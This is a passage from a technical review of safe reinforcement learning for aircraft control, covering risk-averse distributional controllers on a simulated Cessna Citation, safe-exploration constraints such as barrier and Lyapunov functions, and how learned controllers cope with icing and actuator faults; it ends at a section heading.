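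### Risk-averse control of a simulated Citation

Two Delft studies tested distributional learning only in simulation, using a detailed model of the Cessna Citation II, a small business jet that the university uses for research. Both used distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), which Ma, Chen and colleagues developed in *DSAC* by combining soft actor-critic (SAC) with return distributions.

In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) trained controllers to follow changing pitch and roll commands while keeping sideslip at zero. The controllers moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second, and a separate controller managed thrust. Each episode lasted 30 seconds and began in steady flight at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second. The reward penalised tracking error, and the simulated sensors were perfect.

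The team trained ten controllers of each of three kinds for 250 episodes. The first kind, the baseline, used ordinary SAC. The second used DSAC but maximised the average return, and the third used the Wang transform with ξ at −0.5. For bell-shaped returns, the third kind would maximise the average minus half a standard deviation.

| Result | SAC | Risk-neutral DSAC | Risk-averse DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
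| Average return after training | −149 | −122 | −118 |
| Standard deviation of return | 177 | 32 | 31 |
| Normalised tracking error | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

DSAC's clearest improvement was in consistency. Both the risk-neutral and risk-averse versions cut the standard deviation of the return by 82%, far more than chance would explain, while the differences in average return could be due to chance. Risk-averse DSAC also tracked the commands 4% more accurately than SAC, a small but statistically significant improvement. Most of the benefit came from learning the return distribution rather than from risk aversion, since the risk-neutral controllers were almost as consistent as the risk-averse ones.

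Risk aversion mattered more in a separate test near the stall. Seres and colleagues commanded a long climb that ended with a pitch of 45°, which the aircraft could not reach without stalling. The risk-neutral controller deflected the elevator further, began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse one held the angle of attack at about 10° and kept climbing steadily, but it collected less reward because it did not follow the command. A designer would want the risk-averse behaviour, but the evidence comes from one manoeuvre, and the paper gives no failure rate.

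The researchers acknowledge that their measure mixes noise with lack of knowledge, but they argue that the difference does not matter for safety because a controller should avoid both. During exploration in a simulator, though, the designer also has to decide which uncertain actions to collect more data on.

### RUN-DSAC

Homola, Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, trained controllers on the same aircraft model and a similar task. Their method, RUN-DSAC, trains the policy to maximise

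Q(s, a) + μσ(s, a)

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted return and μ is a weight. There are two versions. The Conservative version starts with μ at −1 and avoids uncertain returns. The Risky version starts with μ at 1 and seeks them. In both, the weight shrinks steadily to zero over the first 125 of 250 training episodes. In the second half of training, both versions maximise the average return plus SAC's usual entropy term, and the finished policy makes no use of σ in flight.

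The Conservative version resembles controllability in that it subtracts a measure of unpredictability without changing the value estimates. It also follows the schedule that Gehring and Precup propose, with the most caution at the start. (The published pseudocode sets μ to zero whenever it would be negative. Taken literally, this would turn off the Conservative penalty from the first episode and reward uncertainty after episode 125. The text and results suggest a misprint, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code, which Homola has made public.)

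An episode ended early if the aircraft went below 100 metres, pitched beyond 60° or rolled beyond 75°. The penalty was 200 points for each second left, so losing control after 10 seconds of a 30-second flight meant a 4,000-point penalty. Returns therefore varied most where the aircraft might cross a limit, which made their spread a useful warning of danger. Training included no gusts or sensor noise, so much of the spread probably came from the policy's random actions, the changing commands, and the airspeed and altitude, which the controller could not observe.

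Homola and colleagues trained ten controllers of each kind, with SAC and ordinary DSAC as baselines. These were the averages:

| Result | SAC | DSAC | Risky RUN-DSAC | Conservative RUN-DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error after training | 23.53% | 5.95% | 9.36% | 3.95% |
| Standard deviation of tracking error, in percentage points | 4.40 | 1.15 | 2.48 | 0.42 |
| Return at the end of training | −1,370 | −308 | −448 | −253 |
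| Episodes needed to reach a return of −2,000 | 69 | 17 | 38 | 9 |

The Conservative version tracked the commands a third more accurately than DSAC and learned faster, and both differences were statistically significant. Its final return was also higher, but not significantly. Its flights stayed within the limits after about 25 episodes, while the Risky version took about 125 and SAC took all 250. But 25 episodes are up to 12.5 minutes of flying, and the aircraft still crossed the limits during that time. Reducing the violations to this period would be a large improvement in a simulator, but they would still be unacceptable in a real aircraft without other protection.

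SAC did far worse here than in the earlier study, where it tracked almost as well as DSAC. The two studies measured tracking on different manoeuvres, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap between SAC and DSAC also changed. Homola found SAC very sensitive to the set-up. When he slightly widened the range of the control surfaces, SAC learned quickly in three runs out of ten and poorly in seven, while DSAC learned reliably in all ten. The comparison with DSAC is therefore better evidence that the penalty helps than the comparison with SAC.

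Homola and colleagues tested the trained controllers in five unfamiliar flight conditions, including a gust and a near-stall, and with seven faults, such as ice on the wings and a jammed rudder. The Conservative version had the lowest tracking error in all twelve tests. But it oscillated more than the Risky version near the stall, and more than both the Risky version and DSAC when control surfaces failed. The researchers suggest that it had fitted its behaviour too closely to the training conditions. In the one training run they examined, it met a narrower range of angles of attack than the other controllers did. Avoiding uncertain actions in training may have left it less prepared for unusual conditions.

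Whether caution helps learning also depends on the task. Homola's thesis reports that the Risky version learned faster in a simulated Moon landing, where bold manoeuvres could earn a large reward and the penalty for crashing was relatively small. In the flight task, the Conservative version did much better, even when he limited the pitch and roll commands to 5°. He had expected this restriction to help the Risky version catch up because it made crossing the limits less likely.

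RUN-DSAC also has a short horizon. Its discount factor is 0.98 and it makes 100 decisions a second, so a 4,000-point penalty changes the return by only about 9 points if it is three seconds away, and by less than 0.2 if it is five seconds away. The spread of returns can therefore warn of an imminent loss of control, but it gives almost no warning of a stall that takes ten seconds to develop.

### No direct comparison with TD error

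Neither Delft study includes controllability or any other penalty based on TD error, and neither tests a Gaussian process or an ensemble larger than SAC's usual pair of networks. Gehring and Precup compared their method only with plain Sarsa, on a different simulated aircraft. The results can't be combined into a ranking because the tasks, rewards and learning methods all differ.

The closest comparison comes from Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, who studied which past steps a learner should replay from memory. The usual method replays steps with large TD errors more often. Their alternative uses the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty:

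priority = ½ ln(1 + epistemic ÷ aleatoric)

With the variances from the five-network example and without the extra target term, the rarely tried action gets a priority of about 1.86, and the familiar action in gusts gets about 0.01.

In the first test, five options all had an average reward of 2, but their noise ranged from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2.1. The learner that used TD error kept replaying the noisiest options and ended with less accurate estimates. It also replayed noisy cells too often in a grid with random rewards near the start. On 57 video games, the new priority gave a higher median score than TD error with the same ten-part ensemble, although there were only three runs per game.

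These results show that when some outcomes are noisy, TD error is a poor guide to what a learner can still learn. They don't show that it is a poor guide to danger, because the learner was choosing which stored experiences to train on, not which actions to take.

A fair test would train the same algorithm on the same Citation task with each penalty in turn, tune each penalty's weight with equal care, and count how often the aircraft crossed its limits during training. Until someone runs this test, the case for using the spread of returns instead of TD error in flight rests on the fact that it reflects more of each action's long-term consequences, and on DSAC's results against weaker baselines. The argument for ensembles and Gaussian processes is that they can identify actions on which the learner has little data.

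## How can exploration be kept to states from which the aircraft can recover?

Controllability and the other measures of uncertainty only rank actions, so a high enough estimated value can outweigh any penalty. With ω at 0.5, an action worth 12 points with a controllability score of −8 totals 8, while an action worth 8 points with a score of −1 totals 7.5. The learner ranks the first action higher even if it leads to an unrecoverable dive. A constraint removes such an action before the learner compares values.

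An aircraft can have a perfect controllability score when a crash is certain, or a poor one during a turn in gusty air at 3,000 metres from which it could easily recover. A constraint therefore allows only actions after which the aircraft could still recover. These actions keep it in a safe set, the states from which some known control can keep it out of danger indefinitely.

Penalties for danger can even encourage dangerous behavior. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, trained a simulated car with several methods that subtracted one point for every step outside the safety limits. With some of these methods, the car appears to have learned to crash or leave the road, because a crash ended the episode with the loss of one point, while driving on would have lost more points.

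A designer can combine the two approaches. The constraint determines which actions the learner may try, and a measure such as controllability ranks those actions.

### An altitude floor

Suppose an aircraft must stay above the ground and can always accelerate upwards at 5 m/s². If it is sinking at speed v, it needs a height of v² ÷ (2 × 5) to stop. At 20 m/s, that is

20² ÷ 10 = 40 m

The constraint allows an action that leaves the aircraft at 50 m with this sink rate, because an immediate pull-up would still leave 10 m to spare. It rules out one that leaves the aircraft at 35 m, because even with an immediate pull-up the aircraft would hit the ground about 2.6 seconds later at 7 m/s.

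During those 2.6 seconds the aircraft is still flying, so a check for ground contact at the next step would give no warning until the last step before impact. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) call such states "lead-to-fatal" in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*. The safe set has to exclude these states as well as the crash itself.

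Fewer actions are safe near the edge of the set. If the aircraft is at 40.5 m and sinking at 20 m/s, pushing down at 5 m/s² for 0.02 s would leave it at 40.1 m and sinking at 20.1 m/s, but recovery from that sink rate takes 40.4 m. The constraint therefore rules out this action, and a backup controller pulls up instead. At 500 m, the learner can explore sink rates of up to about 70 m/s. Run-time assurance can apply the same switch to a backup controller when a finished policy is in service.

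The 40 m figure assumes that the sink rate falls smoothly. Squires and colleagues derive a formula for a controller that changes the sink rate in steps. The formula gives 40.2 m at 50 decisions a second and 41 m at 10. An error in the assumed acceleration matters much more. If ice on the wings reduced the available acceleration to 4 m/s², the aircraft would need 50 m.

A real wing also needs enough airspeed to produce the upward acceleration, and pulling up too hard can stall it. The safe set must therefore account for airspeed and angle of attack as well as height and sink rate. With so many variables, the set usually has no simple formula, and each of the main methods for finding it relies on some assumption.

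### Acting only when there is a way back

The altitude example has a backup manoeuvre, the pull-up. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents SHERPA (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm), an algorithm for cases where the designer cannot supply a backup that works everywhere. Before the learner takes an action, SHERPA searches for a short series of commands that would follow the action and bring the aircraft close to a state it has already visited. If it finds none, the learner must choose another action.

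Returning to a visited state is useful because the aircraft has already flown through it safely. If it could return to exactly the same state, it could repeat its earlier actions and fly the same loop indefinitely, at least in still air. SHERPA only requires the aircraft to return close to a visited state, which is a weaker form of safety.

SHERPA needs ranges that contain the aircraft's true behaviour, rather than an exact model. It also assumes that the aircraft can sense danger within some distance. The backups have to be short because the uncertainty in predictions made from ranges grows quickly. If the acceleration could be anything from 4 to 6 m/s², the predicted position is uncertain by 1 m after one second and by 25 m after five.

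SHERPA avoided the dangerous states in a simplified, simulated quadrotor task. For aircraft with more complex dynamics, the researchers developed OptiSHERPA, which uses safety metrics to compare possible commands. They applied it to a simulated altitude-control task.

The 2016 study tested two earlier metrics on a similar task and shows why keeping exploration to recoverable states is difficult. A simulated aircraft flying at about 91 m/s had to avoid a stall and stay within 24 m of its starting altitude for a minute. The elevator's effect could differ from the model by up to 5%. One metric used a map of known and suspected dangers, and the other favoured states close to those already visited. With random actions, the aircraft stayed within its limits for six seconds on average. The danger map raised this average to about 15 seconds, and 15.7% of runs lasted the full minute. Favouring states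 close to those already visited raised it to 35 seconds, and 22% of runs lasted the full minute.

Both metrics used predictions that extended at most half a second ahead. An elevator changes altitude slowly because it first changes the pitch rate, then the angle of attack and then the flight path. At 91 m/s, a 4° descent loses about 3 m in half a second, so the predictions did not reach the altitude limit until it was too late to level off. When every prediction was unsafe, the controller chose an action at random.

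A preference for predictable flight can also cause a failure. In one run with the familiarity metric, the aircraft began a gentle descent, and the controller held the descent because it had become familiar. The aircraft then descended through the limit. In a simulated room, a quadrotor using the same metric completed only 44% of its runs. In some of the completed runs it circled the whole time, which was safe but meant that it stopped exploring. With the danger map, which suited this simpler task better, the quadrotor completed every run.

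### Lyapunov functions with a learned model

Berkenkamp and colleagues look for a mathematical guarantee instead of searching for a backup at every step. They use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. A mechanical system's total energy is often a good choice. If each step under the policy lowers this number whenever it is no higher than some limit c, an aircraft that starts below c stays below it and eventually reaches the target.

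The learner does not know the true dynamics, so it relies on a statistical model with error bars and uses the worst value within them. For example, the number might be 5 in the current state, and the model might predict 4.2 for the next. If the error is at most 0.5, the worst case is 4.7, which is still below 5. If the error could be 1, the worst case is 5.2, and the learner can't treat the policy as safe in this state. More data could narrow the error bars and enlarge the safe set.

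Exploratory actions can move the aircraft away from the target, as long as the worst case stays within the limit. If c is 8, an action from the same state with a predicted result of 6.5 ± 1 is acceptable, because the current policy can bring the aircraft back from 7.5. Among the acceptable actions, the algorithm chooses the one with the widest error bars. Selecting actions by controllability would favor the opposite, but here the constraint already excludes actions whose worst case exceeds the limit, so the learner can choose among the rest for the information they provide.

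Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor balances it. The initial model had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe set had grown and the controller performed much better. The pendulum never fell during training. The practical version had weaker guarantees than the theory because it used narrower error bars that covered each state separately instead of all states together.

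The theoretical guarantee fails with probability at most δ, which the designer chooses. A very small δ costs surprisingly little, because the error bars depend on

√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γₙ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. If γₙ + 1 is 20, lowering δ from 5% to one in a billion widens this part of the error bars by only a third. But the result holds only if the assumptions about the dynamics are true, and nobody can establish those with one-in-a-billion confidence. The theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which rules out gusts unless the aircraft can measure them.

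### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function requires progress towards a target, but an aircraft can be safe without making any. A barrier function only has to stay at or above zero. In the altitude example, it could be the spare height:

h = height − v² ÷ 10

At 50 m and a sink rate of 20 m/s, h is 10. In the version that Squires and colleagues use, each action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(current state)

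With λ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, one action may use up at most half of the remaining margin h, so it may lower h from 10 to 5 but no further. If the learner's action would break this rule, an override replaces it, ideally with the closest action that satisfies the rule.

Finding the closest safe action is fast when actions affect the motion linearly and time is continuous. But an aircraft's bank angle affects its motion nonlinearly, and a learned controller acts in steps. Some researchers derive the barrier for continuous time and then run it in steps, and Squires and colleagues say a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues does this. This approach requires short steps, which make learning harder. An earlier fixed-wing simulation needed 200 steps a second to avoid collisions.

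Squires and colleagues instead derived a barrier for a drone that makes ten decisions a second. The drone had to keep its speed between 15 and 20 m/s, its altitude above 400 m, and its pitch within limits. The recovery manoeuvre levels the wings, raises the nose if the drone is descending, and sets the thrust to hold the speed. One manoeuvre has to keep the drone within all the limits, because with separate manoeuvres a slow aircraft near the ground might have to both lower its nose to regain speed and raise it to avoid the ground.

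The simulated drone had to fly past five waypoints, each 100 m beyond the last and up to 25 m higher or lower. Training with the barrier produced no unsafe episodes. The five methods without it each produced at least 10,000, even though four of them tried to limit danger through costs or learned corrections. Two of those four came close to zero violations only near the end of training and never learned the task.

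The drone with the barrier earned only slightly less reward than the drone with no safety measures. Squires and colleagues attribute the difference to waypoints that they deliberately placed out of safe reach. At the maximum allowed pitch of 10°, the drone could climb only about 17 m between waypoints that might differ by 25 m in altitude.

A version of the override that always switched to the full recovery manoeuvre did almost as well as one that looked for an action close to the learner's choice, and it trained 1.7 times faster. It also intervened least often, probably because the learner found ways to avoid triggering it. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to explain to a regulator than a second neural network. It also doesn't change during training, so the learner always gets the same result from the same unsafe choice.

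This experiment is good evidence that a learner can adapt to a strict constraint, but weaker evidence about safety in a real aircraft. The barrier and the simulator used the same equations, so the proof already implied that there would be no violations. The equations also made recovery easier than it would be in a real aircraft, because the controller set the lift directly, with no delay while an elevator raised the nose. By the paper's formula, a drone descending at 10° and 17.5 m/s needs only about 0.9 m of height to recover.

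### Reachability and the worst gust

Reachability analysis starts from the states the aircraft must avoid and works backwards. It finds every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force the aircraft into danger, whatever the controller did. The remaining states form the safe set. The designer must set a limit on the disturbance, and this limit has a large effect. In the altitude example, suppose that a downdraught can take away some of the 5 m/s² of upward acceleration:

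| Worst loss of acceleration | Acceleration left | Height needed at a sink rate of 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 1 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 67 m |
| 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 100 m |

If the limit is too low, a strong gust can push the aircraft past the constraint, but setting it too high keeps the learner out of states that are almost always safe.

The abstract of Jeremy Gillula's seminar at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab describes Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability, a method that places the learner inside a second controller. That controller uses reachability analysis to try to guarantee safety against the worst disturbance. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the guarantee of one such method depends on a differential equation solved only approximately.

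Computation is another obstacle, because a common approach divides each variable into intervals and checks every combination. Mannucci and colleagues used 25 intervals for each of four variables in their altitude task, which gave 390,625 cells. The same division would give about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells for the 12 variables of Gehring and Precup's helicopter. Berkenkamp and colleagues also check safety on a grid, so their method has the same problem. The drone's barrier function avoids it because it is a formula the computer can evaluate directly, but someone had to derive that formula for one particular model.

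### Controllers that share one certificate

The methods described so far check individual actions. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, instead give the learner a fixed list of feedback laws, which are rules that turn the current errors into motor commands. They prove in advance that the learner can safely switch between these laws in any order. The learner chooses only which law to use, even when it explores at random.

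It is not enough for each law to be stable by itself. Suppose two laws act on two errors, x and y. At each step, law A changes x to 0.5x + 2y and y to 0.5y. Law B changes x to 0.5x and y to 2x + 0.5y. Either law alone eventually removes both errors, but alternating between them makes the errors grow:

| Step | Law A only (x, y) | A and B in turn (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
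| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9, 2.13 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.06 |

Tsai and colleagues keep the aircraft inside a safe set by requiring all the control laws to share one Lyapunov function. Each law must decrease the function's value whenever the state is near the edge of the set, so no sequence of laws can take the aircraft outside. This property is called forward invariance, and the shared function is the certificate. The learner needs no filter during flight. The proof assumes an exact model, motors that never reach their limits and no delay. It covers only the errors included in the certificate.

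The researchers tested a list of 81 laws on a simulated 1.5 kg quadrotor that had to fly a short distance and hover. The learner chose a law every tenth of a second. Its average hover error was 10.9 mm, compared with 13.3 mm for a fixed law from the middle of the list. Every flight in normal conditions was safe. The team also ran 700 simulations from different points in the safe set, some close to its edge, and none left the set. In 100 of these, the laws switched at random, much as they would during exploration.

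For comparison, Tsai and colleagues trained another learner on 81 laws that were individually stable but for which they found no shared certificate. They then tested all the controllers under conditions that the proof does not cover:

| Condition | Fixed law, safe flights | Learner with certificate, safe flights | Learner without certificate, safe flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
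| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensor delay of 60 ms | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Wind, noise, delay and an inaccurate model | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sensor delay of 100 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The certificate may not account for the whole difference, because the uncertified list also included more extreme settings. Every controller failed at a delay of 100 ms, which shows that a valid proof can be far from the behaviour of a real machine. The certified learner also performed less well in a 2 m/s wind, reaching its destination on time in 82% of flights, while the other two controllers always did.

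The method also limits the learner to finding a better schedule for the 81 laws, so it can't discover a new way to recover from a stall. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a shared certificate may exclude useful laws. These restrictions could rule out much of the benefit of a controller meant to improve on existing autopilots at the edge of the flight envelope.

### Caution, and safe sets that grow

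Critics of safe exploration argue that a learner confined to what it already knows never finds the best policy. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) observe that most existing methods that guarantee safety without a model are limited to local optima, policies that no small change can improve. For example, a gentle controller and a much more aggressive one might both be safe, while every controller between them oscillates dangerously. A learner that makes only small, safe changes would never get from the first to the second.

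Part of the answer is to start with a small safe set and enlarge it as data arrive. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that stays in its safe set while actively gathering data to expand it. In the altitude example, a designer might at first assume only 3 m/s² of upward acceleration, so the aircraft would need 67 m to stop a 20 m/s descent. If pull-ups at high altitude then show that at least 4.5 m/s² is available, the required height falls to 44 m, and the learner can explore 23 m lower without having taken any risk near the ground.

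This works only if the measurements apply at the lower altitude, with the same airspeed and weight and with clean wings. If the aircraft changes afterwards, the expanded safe set may be more dangerous than the conservative one it replaced.

Berkenkamp and colleagues partly answer the objection that safe exploration is too cautious. They prove that their idealised method eventually explores nearly everything that a learner with almost exact knowledge of the safe states could reach from the same start. But the result applies to one chosen Lyapunov function, and a poor choice can leave out safe states. They also gave up this guarantee in the practical version they tested on the pendulum.

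A designer can also increase the difficulty of the task in stages. De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen propose this for primary flight control in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns*, using a model that the system estimates as it flies. Their method is for linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. Linearity is a reasonable approximation for small movements around steady flight, but not for a stall.

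The stall is the hardest case for every method that expands a safe set from the inside. These methods use measurements in safe states to predict what will happen just outside the set, and such predictions are unreliable where the wing suddenly loses lift. If the model allows for this loss, the safe set stops growing before the stall, but otherwise it may grow to include states from which the aircraft can't recover. A controller can therefore learn stall recovery safely in the air only if it has a backup that already works in a stall. Without one, it has to learn stall recovery in simulation.

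## What happens to these measures when the aircraft or its surroundings change?

Controllability scores, safe sets and disagreement between networks all summarise how the aircraft behaved in the past. When ice, damage or a failed sensor changes that behaviour, these measures can still rate an action that has become dangerous as safe. Several recent studies, almost all in simulation, test how well learned controllers cope with such changes and how quickly a monitor can detect them.

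### The changes that matter in flight

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes by the part of the learning problem they affect: the starting states, the dynamics (how the state responds to an action), the rewards or the observations. Most changes in flight affect the dynamics or the observations.

| Change | What differs for the controller | Example |
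|---|---|---|
| Simulator to aircraft | Dynamics and observations | The X8 oscillated in flight but not in its first simulator |
| Icing | Dynamics | The wing stalls at a lower angle of attack and has more drag |
| Structural damage | Dynamics | The X8 needed a different elevon position after its repair |
| Actuator fault | Dynamics | The elevator moves less than the controller commands |
| Sensor fault | Observations | The pitch sensor reads 3° too low |
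| Unfamiliar turbulence | Dynamics | Gusts are stronger than any in training |

The reward formula stays fixed in flight, but its result can be wrong if it depends on a faulty sensor. If a pitch sensor reads 3° too low, the controller holds the nose 3° too high and still calculates a perfect reward.

The speed of the change also matters. An elevator can jam in an instant, while ice may build up over many minutes without any single step looking unusual.

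### An averaged score reacts late

With a step size of α′, the controllability score still has (1 − α′)ⁿ of the gap to its new level to close after n visits to the same table entry. With α′ at 0.002, 500 visits leave

0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The score has therefore closed 63% of the gap. At 50 decisions a second, this takes 10 seconds if the aircraft stays in the same entry. If a fault raises the average error from 1 point to 6, the score falls from −1 to only about −4.2 in that time. If the aircraft visits the entry once every 100 steps, the same adjustment takes about 17 minutes.

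A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the score noisier. With α′ at 0.1, the score closes 63% of the gap in about 10 visits, but it fluctuates by about 23% of the spread in individual errors even when nothing has changed, compared with 3% at 0.002. A learner that uses features instead of a table updates similar states together, which helps if the fault affects them all in the same way.

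Averaging over many measurements can also hide a change. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car together with a world model, a network that predicts the car's future measurements and rewards. They then put socks on the real car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error hardly rose, even though the error in the rate of turn had a clear peak.

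### Changes the reward does not measure

TD error depends on the reward and two value estimates. If a change affects none of these, the error stays the same however dangerous the change is.

A shrinking stall margin is the most worrying example. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Gavra and van Kampen (2024) simulate ice on a Cessna Citation by lowering the maximum angle of attack by 30% and adding drag. If the clean wing stalls at 15°, the iced wing stalls at 10.5°, and an aircraft turning at a 9° angle of attack has a margin of 1.5° instead of 6°. Their reward penalises tracking errors and early crashes but not a small stall margin. As long as the aircraft follows its commands, the rewards, value estimates and TD error stay the same. The value function learned its estimates from the clean aircraft, so they don't reflect the smaller margin.

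The extra drag could reveal the ice, but in this simulation a separate automatic throttle controls the thrust, and the learned controller does not receive the airspeed. The controller therefore has little information with which to detect the ice before the stall.

A designer who added a penalty for flying close to the stall would need to base it on the aircraft's current stall angle, which an ordinary angle-of-attack sensor does not measure. A penalty that began at a fixed 11° would not apply until the iced wing in this example had already stalled.

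### Networks that agree and are wrong

Each network in an ensemble bases its prediction on the current state and the chosen action. If the elevator loses 70% of its effect, neither input changes at first, so the networks make the same predictions as before and their disagreement does not increase. For example, five networks might predict that a command will raise the nose by between 0.9° and 1.1°, but it rises by only 0.3°. Their disagreement is small, although every prediction is wrong by at least 0.6°. It increases only when the fault has taken the aircraft into states unlike those in the training data.

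Even then, disagreement may not show how large the errors are. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared disagreement with prediction error in five world models trained from different random starts. The two had a correlation of 0.68 in states that the trained policy normally visits, but only 0.03 in states reached by random actions, where disagreement was almost useless for identifying the worst predictions. An exploring aircraft most needs reliable estimates in such unfamiliar states. Combining disagreement with a measure of how closely a state resembled the training data ranked the errors better overall.

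Other researchers trust disagreement between the networks more. *Biased Dreams* (2026) uses it to select unfamiliar starting states and cites earlier work that found it reliable for single-step predictions when conditions change. That finding is compatible with the elevator example if the changed conditions gave the networks unfamiliar inputs, but a fault may at first change only the outcome and leave the inputs familiar.

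### A safe set for an aircraft that no longer exists

In the altitude example, stopping a 20 m/s descent takes 40 m with an upward acceleration of 5 m/s², but 67 m if ice cuts the acceleration to 3 m/s². A constraint based on the 40 m figure still allows this descent rate at an altitude of 45 m. Even if the backup controller pulls up immediately from there, the aircraft hits the ground about 2.9 seconds later at 11 m/s. The monitor and the backup controller both work as designed, but they fail to prevent the crash because the model they rely on is out of date.

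Between 67 m and 40 m, the old constraint classifies the aircraft as recoverable when it isn't. An aircraft sinking at 20 m/s passes through this band in 1.3 seconds. A controllability score that takes 10 seconds to reflect most of a change would be much too slow to correct the constraint, even if the ice affected its errors.

Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachability analysis can all lose their guarantees when the aircraft or its surroundings change, unless the designer allowed for the change in advance. A statistical model's error bars may also stay too narrow because they still reflect the old measurements. Domberg and Schildbach discard data from before a detected change when they retrain, since the earlier dynamics may no longer apply. The equivalent for a safe set would be to return to a smaller set that allows for ice or damage until new measurements justify enlarging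 it.

### Fault tests with an evolved population

Two Delft studies used a detailed simulation of the Citation to measure how well learned controllers track commands after the aircraft or its surroundings change. Neither tested an uncertainty measure or a safe set.

Gavra and van Kampen trained a population of 10 or 50 neural-network policies alongside one that learned by TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning method. In each generation, their algorithm kept the best policies, combined some of them and randomly altered others. They classed a state as near-dangerous if the angle of attack was at least 11° or the bank angle at least 60°. The "safety-informed" alterations changed a weight less if the policy's actions in those states depended strongly on it. These alterations discouraged unsafe policies but did not rule them out.

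The policies trained without faults, at 2,000 m and 90 m/s. These are the results for the best policies from the population of 50, compared with TD3 trained alone:

| Fault | How the simulation changed | Tracking error compared with TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Iced wings | Maximum angle of attack 30% lower, drag coefficient 0.06 higher | Significantly lower |
| Shifted weight | Centre of gravity 0.25 m further back | Significantly lower |
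| Limited aileron | Deflection no more than 1° either way | 45% lower |
| Limited elevator | Deflection no more than 2.5° either way | Significantly lower |
| Weak elevator | 30% of normal effect | 6.4% lower, possibly by chance |
| Jammed rudder | Stuck at 15° | TD3 better by 6.1% |

The aileron result shows why a fault affects some policies less than others. The evolved policy had learned smooth control with such small deflections that it stayed within the 1° limit and tracked its commands as well as before, without needing to recognise the fault. TD3 had learned to use large, rapid deflections and still commanded nearly 10°.

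The comparison also favours the population because Gavra and van Kampen identified its best policy for each case, and the best policy differed between faults. An aircraft could not make that choice unless its fault was known or it could test the policies as it flew. Gavra and van Kampen recommend developing a way to select a policy in flight as the next step.

Results also varied when only the flight condition changed. At 150 m/s, where the control surfaces are more effective, TD3's tracking error rose by 35%, while the error of the smaller population's best policy did not rise. At 10,000 m, where the thin air makes the aircraft respond sluggishly, tracking error rose by 60% for the larger population's best policy but by only 31% for TD3. Sensor noise and a three-second gust of 4.6 m/s made little difference to any of these policies. A policy that tolerates one kind of change may therefore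 do relatively badly under another.

### Fault tests with learning in flight

Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025), in *Safe & Intelligent Control*, let part of the controller keep learning during the simulated flight. They first trained a policy with DSAC, as in the earlier Delft studies, then froze its layers and inserted new ones between them. The new layers initially passed signals through unchanged, so the combined network began with exactly the trained policy. A second algorithm, incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP), then adjusted the new layers 100 times a second. They also built the same kind of hybrid with ordinary SAC.

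The task was to follow a changing roll command while holding pitch and sideslip at zero. Ten seconds into the flight, the elevator lost 70% of its effect or the ailerons lost 90%. The average tracking errors, including those from the same task without a fault, were:

| Controller | No fault | Weak elevator | Weak ailerons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC only | 16.6% | 18.4% | 28.5% |
| SAC with learning in flight | 4.1% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
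| DSAC only | 18.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| DSAC with learning in flight | 3.0% | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The hybrids were much more accurate in every case, but most of their advantage existed before the fault. With the weak elevator, the two DSAC controllers' errors differed by 19.2 percentage points, and they already differed by 15.7 points without a fault. The fault added 3.7 points to the frozen controller's error and 0.2 to the hybrid's. The weak ailerons added 10 points to the frozen controller's error and 3.1 to the hybrid's, but those 3.1 points doubled the hybrid's error.

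The elevator test was also fairly easy because the aircraft only had to hold its pitch, which takes little elevator input. The aileron test is better evidence of adaptation because the aircraft had to keep rolling with its ailerons only a tenth as effective as normal.

Even before the fault, learning in flight made the DSAC hybrid track the roll command worse than the frozen policy for the first few seconds. With IDHP's discount factor of 0.7, a reward a tenth of a second away keeps less than 3% of its value. The algorithm can still correct a growing tracking error, but it gives almost no weight to avoiding a stall that is several seconds away.

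### A sudden rise in TD error as an alarm

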